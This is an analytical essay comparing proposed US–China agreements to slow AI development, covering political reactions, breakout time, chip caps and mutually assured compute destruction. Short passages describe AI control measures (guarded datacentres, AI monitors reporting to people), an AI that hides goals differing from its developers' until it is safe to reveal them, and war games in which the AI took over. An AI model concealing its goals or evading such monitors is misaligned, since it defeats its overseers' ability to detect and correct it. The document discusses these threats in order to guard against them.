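The case for waiting depends on political will lasting. In 2026 it grew inside the AI companies. On 28 July, more than 1,200 of their employees, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow down AI research done by AI. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) stresses that they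 wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown and did not ask for one immediately.

Their employers went further on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay supporting slower development and a three-part plan for regulating the industry. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. At the start of the year, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had said they would like to slow down but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

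It is hard to know how much the companies would give up. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and a company that is ahead has less to lose from one. In his second essay, in November, Amodei asked Congress for a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause, while MIRI's draft and Plan A would restrict his company for many years.

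The reaction in Washington was mostly hostile. President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). David Sacks, who shaped the administration's hands-off policy on AI, replied to Amodei that the leading companies could slow down without anyone's permission. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium in two television interviews the next day and said that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*).

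The staff letter had already answered Sacks by explaining that competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. By December, this answer had persuaded few people in power. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

The next Congress may be more receptive to regulating AI. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes heavy regulation but says members of that Congress have shown an appetite for it. He adds that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, want Congress to act decisively rather than leave AI to the states, because AI is central to national security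 and foreign relations. Even if two-thirds of both houses voted to override a veto, an agreement with China would still need a president willing to negotiate it.

The American public supports restraint on AI much more than the White House does. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a late September survey of 2,140 American adults. In it, 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% said it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competition with China, so Trump's main argument against slowing down does not seem to be the public's main concern. Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI.

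These answers do not amount to support for a treaty. The pollsters asked about the speed of AI in the United States, and people who want American companies to slow down might change their minds if they thought China would not slow down too. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which fits a gradual limit better than a ban. Neither party has much to gain from the issue yet, since 39% of adults in the September survey trusted neither to handle AI well. A single poll also cannot show whether concern is rising.

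Trump's opinion matters most until January 2029, and it has changed least. Unless he changes his mind, a strict limit will have to wait for his successor, who might be more willing. In Plan A, companies that kept racing would build superintelligence in 2030, so a limit agreed in 2029 would not be early. If inspectors still needed three years to install their equipment, that agreement would not work until 2032. The tools that the employees asked for in July would shorten the delay, and a president could pay for them without agreeing to any slowdown.

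## Whether to stop AI progress or continue it under limits

Once an agreement was in force, the United States and China would have to decide how to use the time it gained them. They could stop developing more capable AI until they knew how to do it safely, which is Plan S. Or they could let AI improve slowly under supervision, as in Plan A, and use it to help with safety research. A long halt is more appealing if the agreement will last fifty years than if it has an even chance of failing within ten.

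Plan S has several versions. Under MIRI's draft, the halt could last for decades. The AI Futures Project has more sympathy for a version that stops progress for at least three to five years and then lets it continue much more slowly than Plan A would. Supporters of both versions expect people to build superintelligence eventually.

### The case for continuing

Under Plan A, companies would reach expert-level AI about five years after the deal began. Such AI does nearly all intellectual work better than the top human experts. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that both countries would raise a ceiling on AI capability by the same amount at the same time. They would stop raising it in the mid-2030s and put enormous numbers of expert-level systems to work on making superintelligence safe.

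Developers would not have to trust these systems. They would keep them in guarded datacentres, with outside connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan pauses at expert level.

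Eli Lifland prefers Plan A mainly because the deal might not last. He imagines it ending after three years. Under Plan A, researchers would have spent those years working with better and better AI. Under Plan S, which halts AI progress, the world would still be better off than if it had kept racing, but researchers would have got much less useful work out of their AI systems. Lifland also guesses that a halt is more likely to break down than Plan A, though he isn't confident.

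Another Plan A author argues that safety research can go out of date. If the world had paused before researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, much of what they learned about safety during the pause might have been useless afterwards. He therefore thinks a well-run five-year slowdown could achieve more than a ten-year pause at a low level of capability. He gives a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years, 50% if they only impose a crude ten-year cap on compute, and 20% if the race continues. Critics of Plan A most doubt that governments would carry it out well. Rodriguez and Cox report that his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even under Plan A.

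Alexander gives several reasons why going too slowly is risky. The biggest is that the deal could fall apart. The next is that a secret project could use hidden chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion, so a longer halt might give it enough time. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving until dangerous AI no longer needed a large datacentre. Finally, delay prolongs exposure to dangers that advanced AI might help to prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Each extra year of AI safety work would gain less than the one before, while these other risks keep adding up. Alexander thinks this last reason would allow a somewhat longer delay than the others, but still decades rather than centuries.

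The argument about hidden chips is stronger against a halt than against Plan A. During a halt, a secret project gains on legal AI every year and eventually overtakes it, whereas under Plan A it has to catch up with legal AI that keeps improving. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft, acknowledge a version of this problem. Leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

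Lifland concedes that Plan S might be better if the risk of breakdown were very low. Its first phase is simpler, so governments are less likely to make a fatal misjudgment by letting AI improve too quickly. Even then, he would want to reach superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years because of the other dangers and the secret projects.

### The case for a shutdown

MIRI's researchers doubt that AI can do the most important safety research before it becomes too dangerous to use. Early human-level systems might not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would have a better chance but be riskier to build. Scher and colleagues add that developers would need either AI they could trust or a way to get honest work out of AI they couldn't trust, and they think it would be irresponsible to gamble on having either.

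Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), thinks people using AI to work on safety would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks it may be impossible to reach superintelligence safely with anything like modern methods, and that people would push on instead of accepting this. Soares nevertheless calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He doubts it would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

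Kokotajlo shares part of this worry. A very capable AI system might realise that its goals differ from its developers' and hide this until it no longer had to, and developers have no reliable test for this. He answers that Plan A lets the pause at expert level continue indefinitely if the problem remains unsolved. But an indefinite pause needs a lasting agreement just as much as Plan S does, and if it broke down, both countries would have far more capable AI than if Plan S did.

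MIRI's draft is meant to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous system. Before such a system exists, inspectors mostly need to watch for large training runs. Once one exists, they also need to control who runs it and for what, which requires more intrusive checks. A government that left the agreement could also start using the system immediately, without training one first.

Supporters of a shutdown also think a ban would be easier to keep than a moving limit. Under Plan A, officials would have to keep judging which training runs and algorithms were safe. One critic imagines an Indian company publishing a paper about a training dataset that made its AI more pleasant to use, after a lenient Indian regulator apparently approved it. Some academics suspect the data also made the model smarter, but standard tests show no difference, and the paper is too vague for them to work out what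 the company did. American officials must then decide whether to complain, while other countries complain to them about American companies. Another supporter of a halt says AI's present level is a natural place to stop, and that once governments had passed it, they would struggle to find another limit they all recognised.

Arms control history gives this argument some support. The 1963 test ban set a simple rule and is still in force. But it left governments free to test underground, so they gave up much less than they would under a halt to AI. A ban on AI research would also be less simple than a ban on large training runs, because people could dispute whether studying a model's inner workings counts as safety research or as a step towards a better model.

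Even a clear ban can be hard to keep, because its members give up more every year under a fixed limit. Under Plan A, they would have rapid economic growth, and governments would share part of the proceeds with their citizens. According to Mowshowitz, part of the paper's case against Plan S is that a deal is more stable if it lets progress continue and gives people a share of the gains along the way. A ban's clarity and Plan A's shared growth could each plausibly make a deal more stable, but no past agreement shows which effect would be stronger.

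### What the two sides disagree about

Raymond Arnold favours a shutdown (Plan S), although his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, helped produce Plan A. He thinks either plan would be much better than the present race, and that the two are closer than their supporters suggest. Both begin with governments moving AI chips into datacentres that the other side can monitor. Arnold considers this a huge political step, and expects that governments willing to take it would need only two or three more steps to reach a shutdown. He therefore rejects the claim that Plan A is realistic while Plan S is politically impossible. His reasoning seems fair if governments act mainly out of fear, but a president who accepted inspectors partly because Plan A promised fast economic growth might not accept a halt.

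Arnold says the disagreement depends on how much could go wrong politically during a thirty-year pause, whether AI well beyond today's but not yet superhuman could do the hard parts of safety research, and how likely current safety methods are to fail. Some people also care a great deal about whether a superintelligence built in China would be much worse than one built in a democracy. An advocate of Plan A who replied to Arnold said political change was the main issue for him, because such agreements had often broken down in war games he had helped to run. War games are weak evidence, since players have a few hours to make something happen and don't face the real consequences, but these ones did test an agreement like the one proposed.

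Some advocates of Plan A also complain that MIRI's draft has no exit plan. Arnold replies that the draft would create an international body that could approve AI development once developers had made a convincing case that it was safe. One advocate responds that a body that started approving development would then be carrying out something like Plan A. Arnold also sees little difference between the two plans, apart from what each side wants to do first.

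Both plans therefore need someone with the authority to decide when to proceed. In MIRI's draft, an Executive Council would decide, starting with only the United States and China as members. Scher and colleagues suggest that it might lift the restrictions once safety researchers had a record of solving such problems over several years, experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, and there was a cautious, globally monitored project to do the work. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies while the others watched, without a single global regulator. The countries would negotiate until their rules matched.

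The authority in Plan A would have to make difficult decisions much more often than under Plan S. If the two governments could not agree on one, the ceiling would stay where it was, but companies would have built datacentres expecting it to rise. A deadlock under Plan S would leave the halt in place, at least for a while. But one of Plan A's authors imagines talks about restarting AI still dragging on in 2040, while a secret project is a few years from automating AI research. A government that suspected such a project might leave the agreement, even if it had no objection to the halt itself.

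### A breakdown in year six

Suppose an agreement takes effect at the start of 2030, when AI can write all of its developers' software but still needs people to direct the research. The agreement breaks down at the start of 2036, and both countries begin to race. With the chips that existed in 2030, a full-speed race would take 18 months to reach expert-level AI, as in the AI Futures Project's example. Suppose it would take another 12 months to reach superintelligence. A tenth of that time is spent waiting for experiments, and extra chips cannot shorten the wait.

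The companies in Plan A would have had expert-level AI for about a year. At the growth rates Forethought takes from Plan A's documents, the world would have about 1,600 times as much AI compute as in 2030. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, so everything except the waiting would go about 170 times faster.

| Agreement | Best AI in 2036 | Compute compared with 2030 | Time from breakdown to superintelligence |
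|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, new datacentres survive | Expert level | 1,600 times | 5 to 6 weeks |
| Plan A, new datacentres destroyed | Expert level | About the same | 12 months |
| Plan S, chip stock doubles every year | Same as in 2030 | 64 times | 4 to 5 months |
| Plan S, chip stock frozen | Same as in 2030 | About the same | 30 months |
| Plan S, chips and factories dismantled | Same as in 2030, but with few chips to run it | Very little | Possibly more than 10 years |

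The last row uses an estimate by Scher and colleagues that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. Their own draft stops short of dismantling that infrastructure, because they wanted people to keep using existing AI. It lets factories keep making chips under supervision, so its outcome could be closer to the row in which the stock doubles. One of Plan A's authors says that dismantling the chip supply chain is plausibly as good as Plan A or better. He worries that a secret project with 100,000 chips would then matter much more, since nobody else would have many.

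The times for Plan S also depend on the research ban. Better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. Six more years at that pace would cut it by a factor of 729. If the ban slowed progress to a third of the usual speed, the factor would be only 9, but that would still shorten the 30 months considerably.

The 12 months for Plan A could be too long or too short. Forethought expects a country that planned to leave to copy its best models and research elsewhere before anyone destroyed its datacentres. But Plan A's companies would have improved their AI mostly by using more chips, so on the old stock of chips they might be able to run only a few copies of it, slowly.

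Plan A would have produced far more safety research than Plan S by year six. Even a million expert-level systems working at 100 times human speed would do 100 million years of human work in one year, while ten thousand human researchers would do 60,000 years of work during six years of Plan S. But these figures only measure work. Results would also depend on experiments, which take time, and on people deciding which of the AI systems' answers to believe. Kokotajlo thinks a billion such systems could plausibly solve the problem in a few years, so by his estimate one year would probably be too short. Human researchers would probably not have finished either, though Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially.

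Year six may be one of the worst times for Plan A to fail. If it failed in year three, as in Lifland's example, AI would be less capable and the stock of chips much smaller. By year ten, expert-level AI would have had five years to work on safety and might have finished. A breakdown in year six would leave both countries with very capable AI and only the first results of the safety research that AI was supposed to do.

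### The beliefs that decide the choice

The choice between the plans depends on how likely the agreement is to break down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Plan S leads to catastrophe 5% of the time if it lasts and 40% of the time if it breaks down. Plan A leads to catastrophe 10% of the time if it lasts, because supervising more capable AI can go wrong, but only 30% of the time if it breaks down, because researchers have learned more. If each plan has a 50% chance of breaking down, the total risk is 22.5% for Plan S and 20% for Plan A. With these numbers, Plan A is safer whenever the chance of breakdown is above one in three.

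That result depends on the world being safer after a failed Plan A than after a failed Plan S. If the risk after a failed Plan A were 45%, because the race would start with expert-level AI and far more chips, Plan S would be safer however likely a breakdown was, and Lifland's argument from the risk of breakdown would fail. How long the deal would last therefore matters less than whether the extra safety research would outweigh the danger of starting the race closer to superintelligence.

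The choice also depends on which plan one expects to last longer. If Plan A had a 50% chance of breaking down, the first set of numbers would favour Plan S as long as Plan S's chance of breaking down was below about 43%. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in anyone's forecasts, so people who think a ban is easier to keep can agree with Lifland about almost everything else and still reach the opposite conclusion.

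Researchers could learn more about the first belief fairly soon by checking how much AI systems contribute to safety research whose results people can verify. In August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten known faults in small models more than experienced researchers' methods did. That is encouraging for Plan A, but people could already measure these faults, and Soares and Kokotajlo worry most about faults that nobody can see. For an agreement that might end in year six, a halt that also froze the stock of chips looks safer, unless there is a dependable way to remove the extra compute after a breakdown.

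## How an agreement could be built to last or to fail safely

Negotiators can try to make a breakdown both less likely and less harmful, but these aims sometimes conflict. For example, members that grow rich from AI under an agreement have a good reason to stay, but the datacentres that made them rich would also speed up a race if they left. Past treaties contain most of the safeguards that could make a breakdown less likely, so there is some evidence of how well those work, but the safeguards that could limit the harm from a breakdown are mostly untested.

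### Domestic law and support from both parties

A US president can probably leave a treaty without Congress but cannot repeal a law without it. If Congress had written a compute limit into American law, the limit would still bind American companies after a withdrawal. Repeal would need both houses and, under the Senate's usual rules, the votes of 60 of its 100 members. China could watch the repeal debate before deciding whether to race. A hostile administration could still neglect to enforce the law, so China would have to guess how far the law would actually restrain American companies.

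The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to make the banned activities crimes under their own laws. The Senate approved it in 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with votes from both parties, and Congress passed the criminal law the next year. Every president since has kept the United States in the convention. But the country had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so joining did not mean giving up anything it badly wanted. A government can also ignore domestic law, as the Trump administration did when it left the Open Skies Treaty without giving Congress the advance notice the law required. That law applied to the president, whereas a compute limit would apply to companies, which would take a bigger risk by ignoring it because a later administration could prosecute them.

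Agreements with support from both parties have a better record. The ozone agreement had that support and has lasted, while the Iran deal had no Republican votes and ended under the next Republican president. In 1985 the Senate formed a group from both parties to observe the arms talks in Geneva, and three years later it approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5. It must have helped that Reagan, a Republican who took a hard line on the Soviet Union, had negotiated the treaty. Support can also fade, as it did for the ABM Treaty, so a government would have to keep persuading both parties long after the signing.

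In Plan A, the United States and China make their deal first. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says in a July 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that he wishes the plan had shown the United States regulating its own companies by law and then asking China to match it. He suggests making the leading companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training, compared with perhaps half for research and training today. He guesses that this would slow AI progress by 25 to 50%, and that a government could easily check compliance.

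A limit that Americans wanted for their own reasons would depend less on China's behaviour, so it might survive the end of an agreement. Kokotajlo also thinks China would take talks more seriously if the United States had already made some sacrifices. He expects China to catch up only slightly, because its companies copy so much American research. But the United States would have less to offer China if it had already slowed down.

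His group's war games give an idea of what such a law would have to withstand. Around ten of them began with the United States and China wanting a deal like Plan A. In roughly two of those, the players restricted compute but had little insight into how companies used it, and safety research made little progress. A new American administration then removed the limits and raced to superintelligence, and the AI took over. A law could have forced that administration to spend months in Congress before removing the limits.

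### Benefits that a leaver would lose

Iran stayed within the nuclear deal's limits for a year after the United States left, because it hoped to recover the trade the deal had promised. The United States got no comparable ongoing benefit from the deal, so it lost little by leaving. An agreement is more likely to last if every important member gets something from it each year that it would lose by leaving.

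North Korea shows how this can go wrong. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two nuclear reactors and regular deliveries of fuel oil. American officials later accused it of secretly enriching uranium, and in November 2002 the United States and its partners decided to stop the oil deliveries. Within weeks North Korea said it would restart its old reactor, and it expelled the inspectors. The oil had helped to keep the plutonium programme frozen for eight years, but it had not prevented cheating elsewhere, and stopping it as a punishment helped to end the agreement.

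For most countries, the benefit of an AI agreement could be access to chips and AI services. In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues suggest offering members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Under Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten, chip factories would supply only licensed customers, and American and Chinese auditors would check their deliveries. A small country that left would get no more chips. That threat is much weaker against the United States or China, because each has its own chipmakers.

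Plan A would give American voters a more direct reason to stay. In its scenario, every citizen receives a payment that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Even a small fraction of that would create a powerful lobby for whatever kept the money coming. But the money comes from AI, so the payments would give voters little reason to object to a president leaving unless they believed the country would then lose its datacentres.

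### Procedures for settling disputes

Under MIRI's draft, a government that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation. The accused government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer does not settle the matter, the agreement's Executive Council can order an inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. Until it does, other members may watch the site and officials may search anyone who leaves. Scher and colleagues chose these short deadlines so that governments would wait for a ruling before sabotaging or attacking a suspicious datacentre.

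A serious flaw in the procedure is that the council must order inspections by consensus. It would start with only the United States and China as members, so either could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. A council of two cannot use that rule, but it could let each country order a fixed number of inspections a year without the other's consent, as New START did.

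Past procedures have more often prolonged disputes than settled them. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The two governments argued about it for years, partly in the treaty's commission, until a reforming Soviet leadership admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it, meetings of that treaty's commission achieved nothing, and the United States left in 2019. Both disputes could go on for years because one radar or a few missiles changed little. A dispute about an AI training run might have to end within weeks.

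Plan A has no procedure for settling a complaint before it becomes an argument among presidents. The blogger 1a3orn objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that agreements normally limit how much is left to threats and bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes does. A government about to give a rival power over its economy would want to know what steps came before the rival used it. 1a3orn suspects that the gap is no accident, because any tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, replies that openness about research, backed by the threat of destroying datacentres, would be a big improvement on the present even if governments had to improvise in each case. He adds that they could respond to smaller dangers with tariffs and other ordinary pressure.

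The World Trade Organization's experience also supports the doubts about procedures. The United States blocked the appointment of new judges to its appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. No procedure can bind a great power that no longer wants it, but a modest rule could still help with honest disagreements. For example, a disputed project might have to stop for thirty days while experts from both countries examined it, and each side could demand only a limited number of these stops a year.

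### Starting with narrow obligations

Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their ban that starts with much easier promises. The United States and China would begin by promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospital networks and similar targets. They would then exchange yearly confidential reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other before very large training runs. Next they would negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them, and the ban would take effect only after that.

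The ozone agreement grew stronger in steps. In 1987 its members agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and in 1990 they decided to phase them out completely. Substitutes were becoming available, so each step was easier than it had looked a few years before. The Paris Agreement was also meant to grow stronger over time, but most governments missed the 2025 deadline for new climate plans.

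An AI agreement's reporting and inspection duties would probably expand more easily than its limits on compute. Inspectors would get better at their work, and governments would get used to them. But the AI that members were giving up would become more valuable every year, so a small first limit on compute would not guarantee a stricter one later.

### A long breakout time

If an agreement breaks down, the other side needs time to respond. Breakout time is how long a party would need, after leaving or cheating, to reach the capability that the agreement forbids. The Iran deal's negotiators aimed for a breakout time of about a year. They estimated how much weapons-grade uranium one bomb would need, then limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium so that Iran could not produce that amount any faster.

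A similar calculation for AI divides the operations needed to train a dangerous system by the operations a country's chips can perform in a year. An H100 chip performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations a year in practice. If training took 10²⁷ operations, a country with 80,000 H100s would need about a year, and one with a million would need about a month. Some datacentres already hold more than 80,000 chips.

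A low limit on training runs is therefore not enough by itself. A country could obey a limit of 10²⁴ operations for years, use a million chips to serve customers, and still be a month of computing away from a dangerous system. The low limit would slow a breakout somewhat, because developers would have to work through several generations of unfamiliar models, with experiments and mistakes at each step. But the most reliable way to lengthen breakout time is to reduce the number of chips.

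The number would also have to keep falling. Better algorithms have been cutting the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that continued, the same 80,000 chips would give less and less warning:

| Years since signing | Breakout time with 80,000 chips | Chips that would leave a one-year breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 80,000 |
| 1 | 4 months | 27,000 |
| 2 | 6 weeks | 9,000 |
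| 3 | 2 weeks | 3,000 |

A ban on research into better algorithms would slow this decline, which is partly why MIRI's draft includes one. The two countries would also have to agree on how many chips each could keep. If the United States had ten times as many as China, it could break out in five weeks, while China would need a year. For both countries to have equal warning of a breakout, the United States would have to give up most of its advantage.

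Uranium is much easier to measure than AI progress. Nobody knows how many computing operations a dangerous system would need, and an estimate could easily be three times too high, so negotiators who wanted a year of warning might have to aim for three years.

The Iran deal also shows that governments can waste the warning they get. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in mid-2019 and took almost two years to start enriching uranium to 60%. In that time, the other parties neither restored the deal nor agreed on a new one. A long breakout time is most useful if governments have decided beforehand how they will use it.

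### Caps on chip production

A cap on chip production would prevent a compute overhang, so Tom Davidson of Forethought would start with one and let AI improve through better software. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this was a reasonable alternative and that he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that banned new datacentres.

He still prefers to let compute grow, mainly because governments can destroy a datacentre but cannot make researchers forget an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to defeat existing safety methods than larger versions of familiar ones. A safer design might need ten times as much compute. Companies with a growing stock of chips could supply that within a year or two, while companies with a fixed stock would have to run the safer design at a tenth of the scale.

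The main weakness of Davidson's approach is that software leaks to secret projects. He suggests that legal companies could favour algorithms that work only at a very large scale, or design their software and chips together so that stolen software runs badly on other hardware. It is unclear whether researchers could find good algorithms like these when needed. If they could, a production cap would have a much smaller disadvantage.

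### Datacentres abroad and shared keys

If the parties do let compute grow, they need a way to remove it after a breakdown. One of Plan A's methods is to put each country's new datacentres within its rival's reach. The United States would build in Mongolia, which borders China, and China would build in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could send troops to seize the other's datacentres. Kokotajlo expects the staff would destroy their own chips first to keep the enemy from getting them. Both sides would then lose the chips without either having to fire missiles at datacentres just outside Washington or Beijing.

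Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although both governments have their own interests. A Canadian government might not want to host datacentres that its neighbour had promised to attack in a crisis. Kokotajlo replies that other countries could take their place, and that many would want to. Mongolia has almost no AI industry, and in return for hosting it could ask for money, a share of the datacentres or the right to see what happened inside them. It would also gain the power to shut the datacentres down, which makes hosting attractive but gives a third government a say in whether the deal survives. Kokotajlo admits that governments might well fail to agree on who could destroy what.

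Under a system of shared keys, which would need no troops, each new American chip would need regular codes from China to keep working, and each new Chinese chip would need codes from the United States. Scher and colleagues list this kind of licence as an option for their own agreement, along with killswitches and datacentres in third countries. A licence has an advantage over a killswitch because it runs out if no code arrives, while a killswitch must receive a signal, which a government planning to leave could try to block.

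The parties would have to choose how long each code lasted. With monthly codes, a country that left the agreement could race for up to a month after its rival stopped sending codes. Davidson estimates in his Forethought essay that with Plan A's extra chips, an intelligence explosion might take a couple of weeks, or even a day. With hourly codes, a broken cable could halt much of a country's economy. Daily codes, with a host country holding some spares, might be a tolerable compromise, because waiting for experiments would probably make the explosion take well over a day.

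Governments might not trust the keys. A country could find a way around the lock and keep it secret until it left the agreement. Plan A reports that some people said politicians would never rely on such a device, and others said Americans would never agree to build datacentres in Mongolia. It recommends using both methods, so that a country that left would still lose its datacentres if one method failed.

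### Mutually assured compute destruction

Together, the foreign datacentres and the keys would create mutually assured compute destruction. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes it as a version of mutual assured AI malfunction, the idea that countries can deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Under Plan A, the countries would make themselves easy to sabotage on purpose. Each would keep as much compute as it had before the deal in storage that its rival could not reach:

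| Chips | Where they are | Who can destroy them | After a breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, equal to the pre-deal stock | Protected storage | Nobody but the United States | The United States keeps them |
| American, added under the deal | Mongolia | China | Gone |
| Chinese, equal to the pre-deal stock | Protected storage | Nobody but China | China keeps them |
| Chinese, added under the deal | Canada | The United States | Gone |

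Either country could attack the other's new datacentres if that country started an intelligence explosion and ignored demands to stop, if it shut out the monitors, or if a war began for some other reason. The country attacked would then destroy the attacker's new datacentres in return. A government thinking of leaving the agreement in order to race would know that it would lose most of its AI economy and have to race with its old chips, so it would do better to stay.

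This reasoning depends on the other country being willing to act. Forethought's essay points out that nuclear deterrence instead discourages countries from acting. Russia holds back its missiles because America would launch its own in return. By the same logic, China would hesitate to destroy American datacentres because it would lose its own. If the United States broke the deal, China could keep its economy intact by doing nothing.

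Suppose China rates a catastrophe as a loss of 100 and the loss of its new datacentres as 20, and thinks a race with only the old chips would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. It should then destroy the American datacentres only if it believes that letting the United States continue carries a risk above 30%. If China's economy comes to depend on AI so heavily that the loss of its datacentres would rate 60, the threshold rises to 70%, so the threat gets weaker as the deal makes both countries richer.

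China would have another reason to hesitate. By 2040, it would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but if both countries lost their new datacentres, it would fall back to a tenth as much. Davidson adds that governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, since a country that left the agreement could otherwise rebuild quickly. That could mean destroying most of the physical economy, and companies would lobby hard against it.

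Kokotajlo accepts that a government might back out of an agreement. He imagines a new American president who favours AI, and companies that argue plausibly that they can now build superintelligence safely. Other countries doubt the argument, but not enough to wreck their economies over it, so the United States goes ahead. He thinks this would still be safer than today's race, because the world would have had years to study the problem and the remaining risk would look small enough for rivals to tolerate. His reply is fair if governments judge the risk well, but if they underestimate it, the extra compute would make their mistake much more dangerous.

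Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems bomb the datacentres automatically when they detect a violation. That would make the threat much easier to believe, but one false alarm could ruin two economies. It would also go against the two governments' main agreements on AI, which are about keeping humans in charge of weapons. A safer way to make the threat believable would be to use the keys for smaller penalties, such as switching off a tenth of a rival's chips for a week. A government would be more willing to do that than to destroy everything, though it might also be more tempted to use such penalties in unrelated disputes, such as one over tariffs.

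1a3orn worries about this kind of leverage even when the only penalty is total destruction. If China's economy depended less on AI than America's, China might gain from destroying both countries' datacentres, and could threaten this in an unrelated dispute. An unstable president might do it for no good reason. Kokotajlo replies that countries would keep the threat for emergencies because the attacker would suffer too. This works only while both countries would suffer about equally, and no treaty can keep two economies equally dependent on AI.

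It would also be hard to know when to act. Radar can detect a missile launch within minutes, but a dangerous AI project might look like ordinary research, and experts would disagree about it. Kokotajlo agrees that this is a problem, and his group worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous. Under Plan A, companies would publish records of their research as they did it, so that rival companies could point out dangers in each other's work. He says that people who still fear such mistakes should prefer a full shutdown. The parties could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing on a few violations that anyone could recognise, such as keeping inspectors out for more than two days or moving chips without notice, although a dangerous project might involve none of these.

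Davidson also fears that a few days' delay in responding could be too long, because a country leaving the agreement might copy its best models elsewhere or fly in troops to defend its datacentres. He would therefore keep each country's forces far from the datacentres it owns abroad. Accurate published records would help reveal a project quickly, but a government that had tampered with the monitoring equipment could publish false ones.

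Friedman thinks vulnerable datacentres could provoke the attack they are supposed to deter. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines can wait out a false alarm, because the submarines would survive a first strike. It would be less willing to wait if its most valuable datacentres might be destroyed within an hour. Striking first would not save them, though, since the rival could still stop sending codes. The greater danger is that a frightened government would start racing at full speed while its chips still worked, although codes that expired quickly would leave it little time.

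The arrangement becomes harder to manage when more countries have large datacentres. If Europe caught up, it might put some of its datacentres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then have to rely on China to destroy part of Europe's compute, and could do little if China and Europe decided to race together.

The Plan A team called Davidson's and 1a3orn's criticisms constructive in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, and its replies concede a good deal to them. Mutually assured compute destruction would probably deter an open race in the first few years, while the datacentres are new and fear of AI is recent. It looks much less reliable against a gradual violation in the late 2030s.

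### One large agreement or several small ones

Friedman would replace the single deal with commitments added in layers. The United States and China could begin by warning each other about large training runs, opening some civilian datacentres to inspectors and agreeing on tests for a few catastrophic abilities. In return, Washington might ease its export controls on China somewhat, and could tighten them again later. If these first steps worked, stricter duties would follow, and something like Plan A would be a distant possibility.

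| | One large agreement | A series of small ones |
|---|---|---|
| Durability | One dispute can end everything | Easy parts can survive the loss of hard ones |
| Speed | Slow to start, but reaches a real limit at once | Quick to start, but may take decades to reach a real limit |
| Protection | High while it lasts | Low until the parties limit compute |

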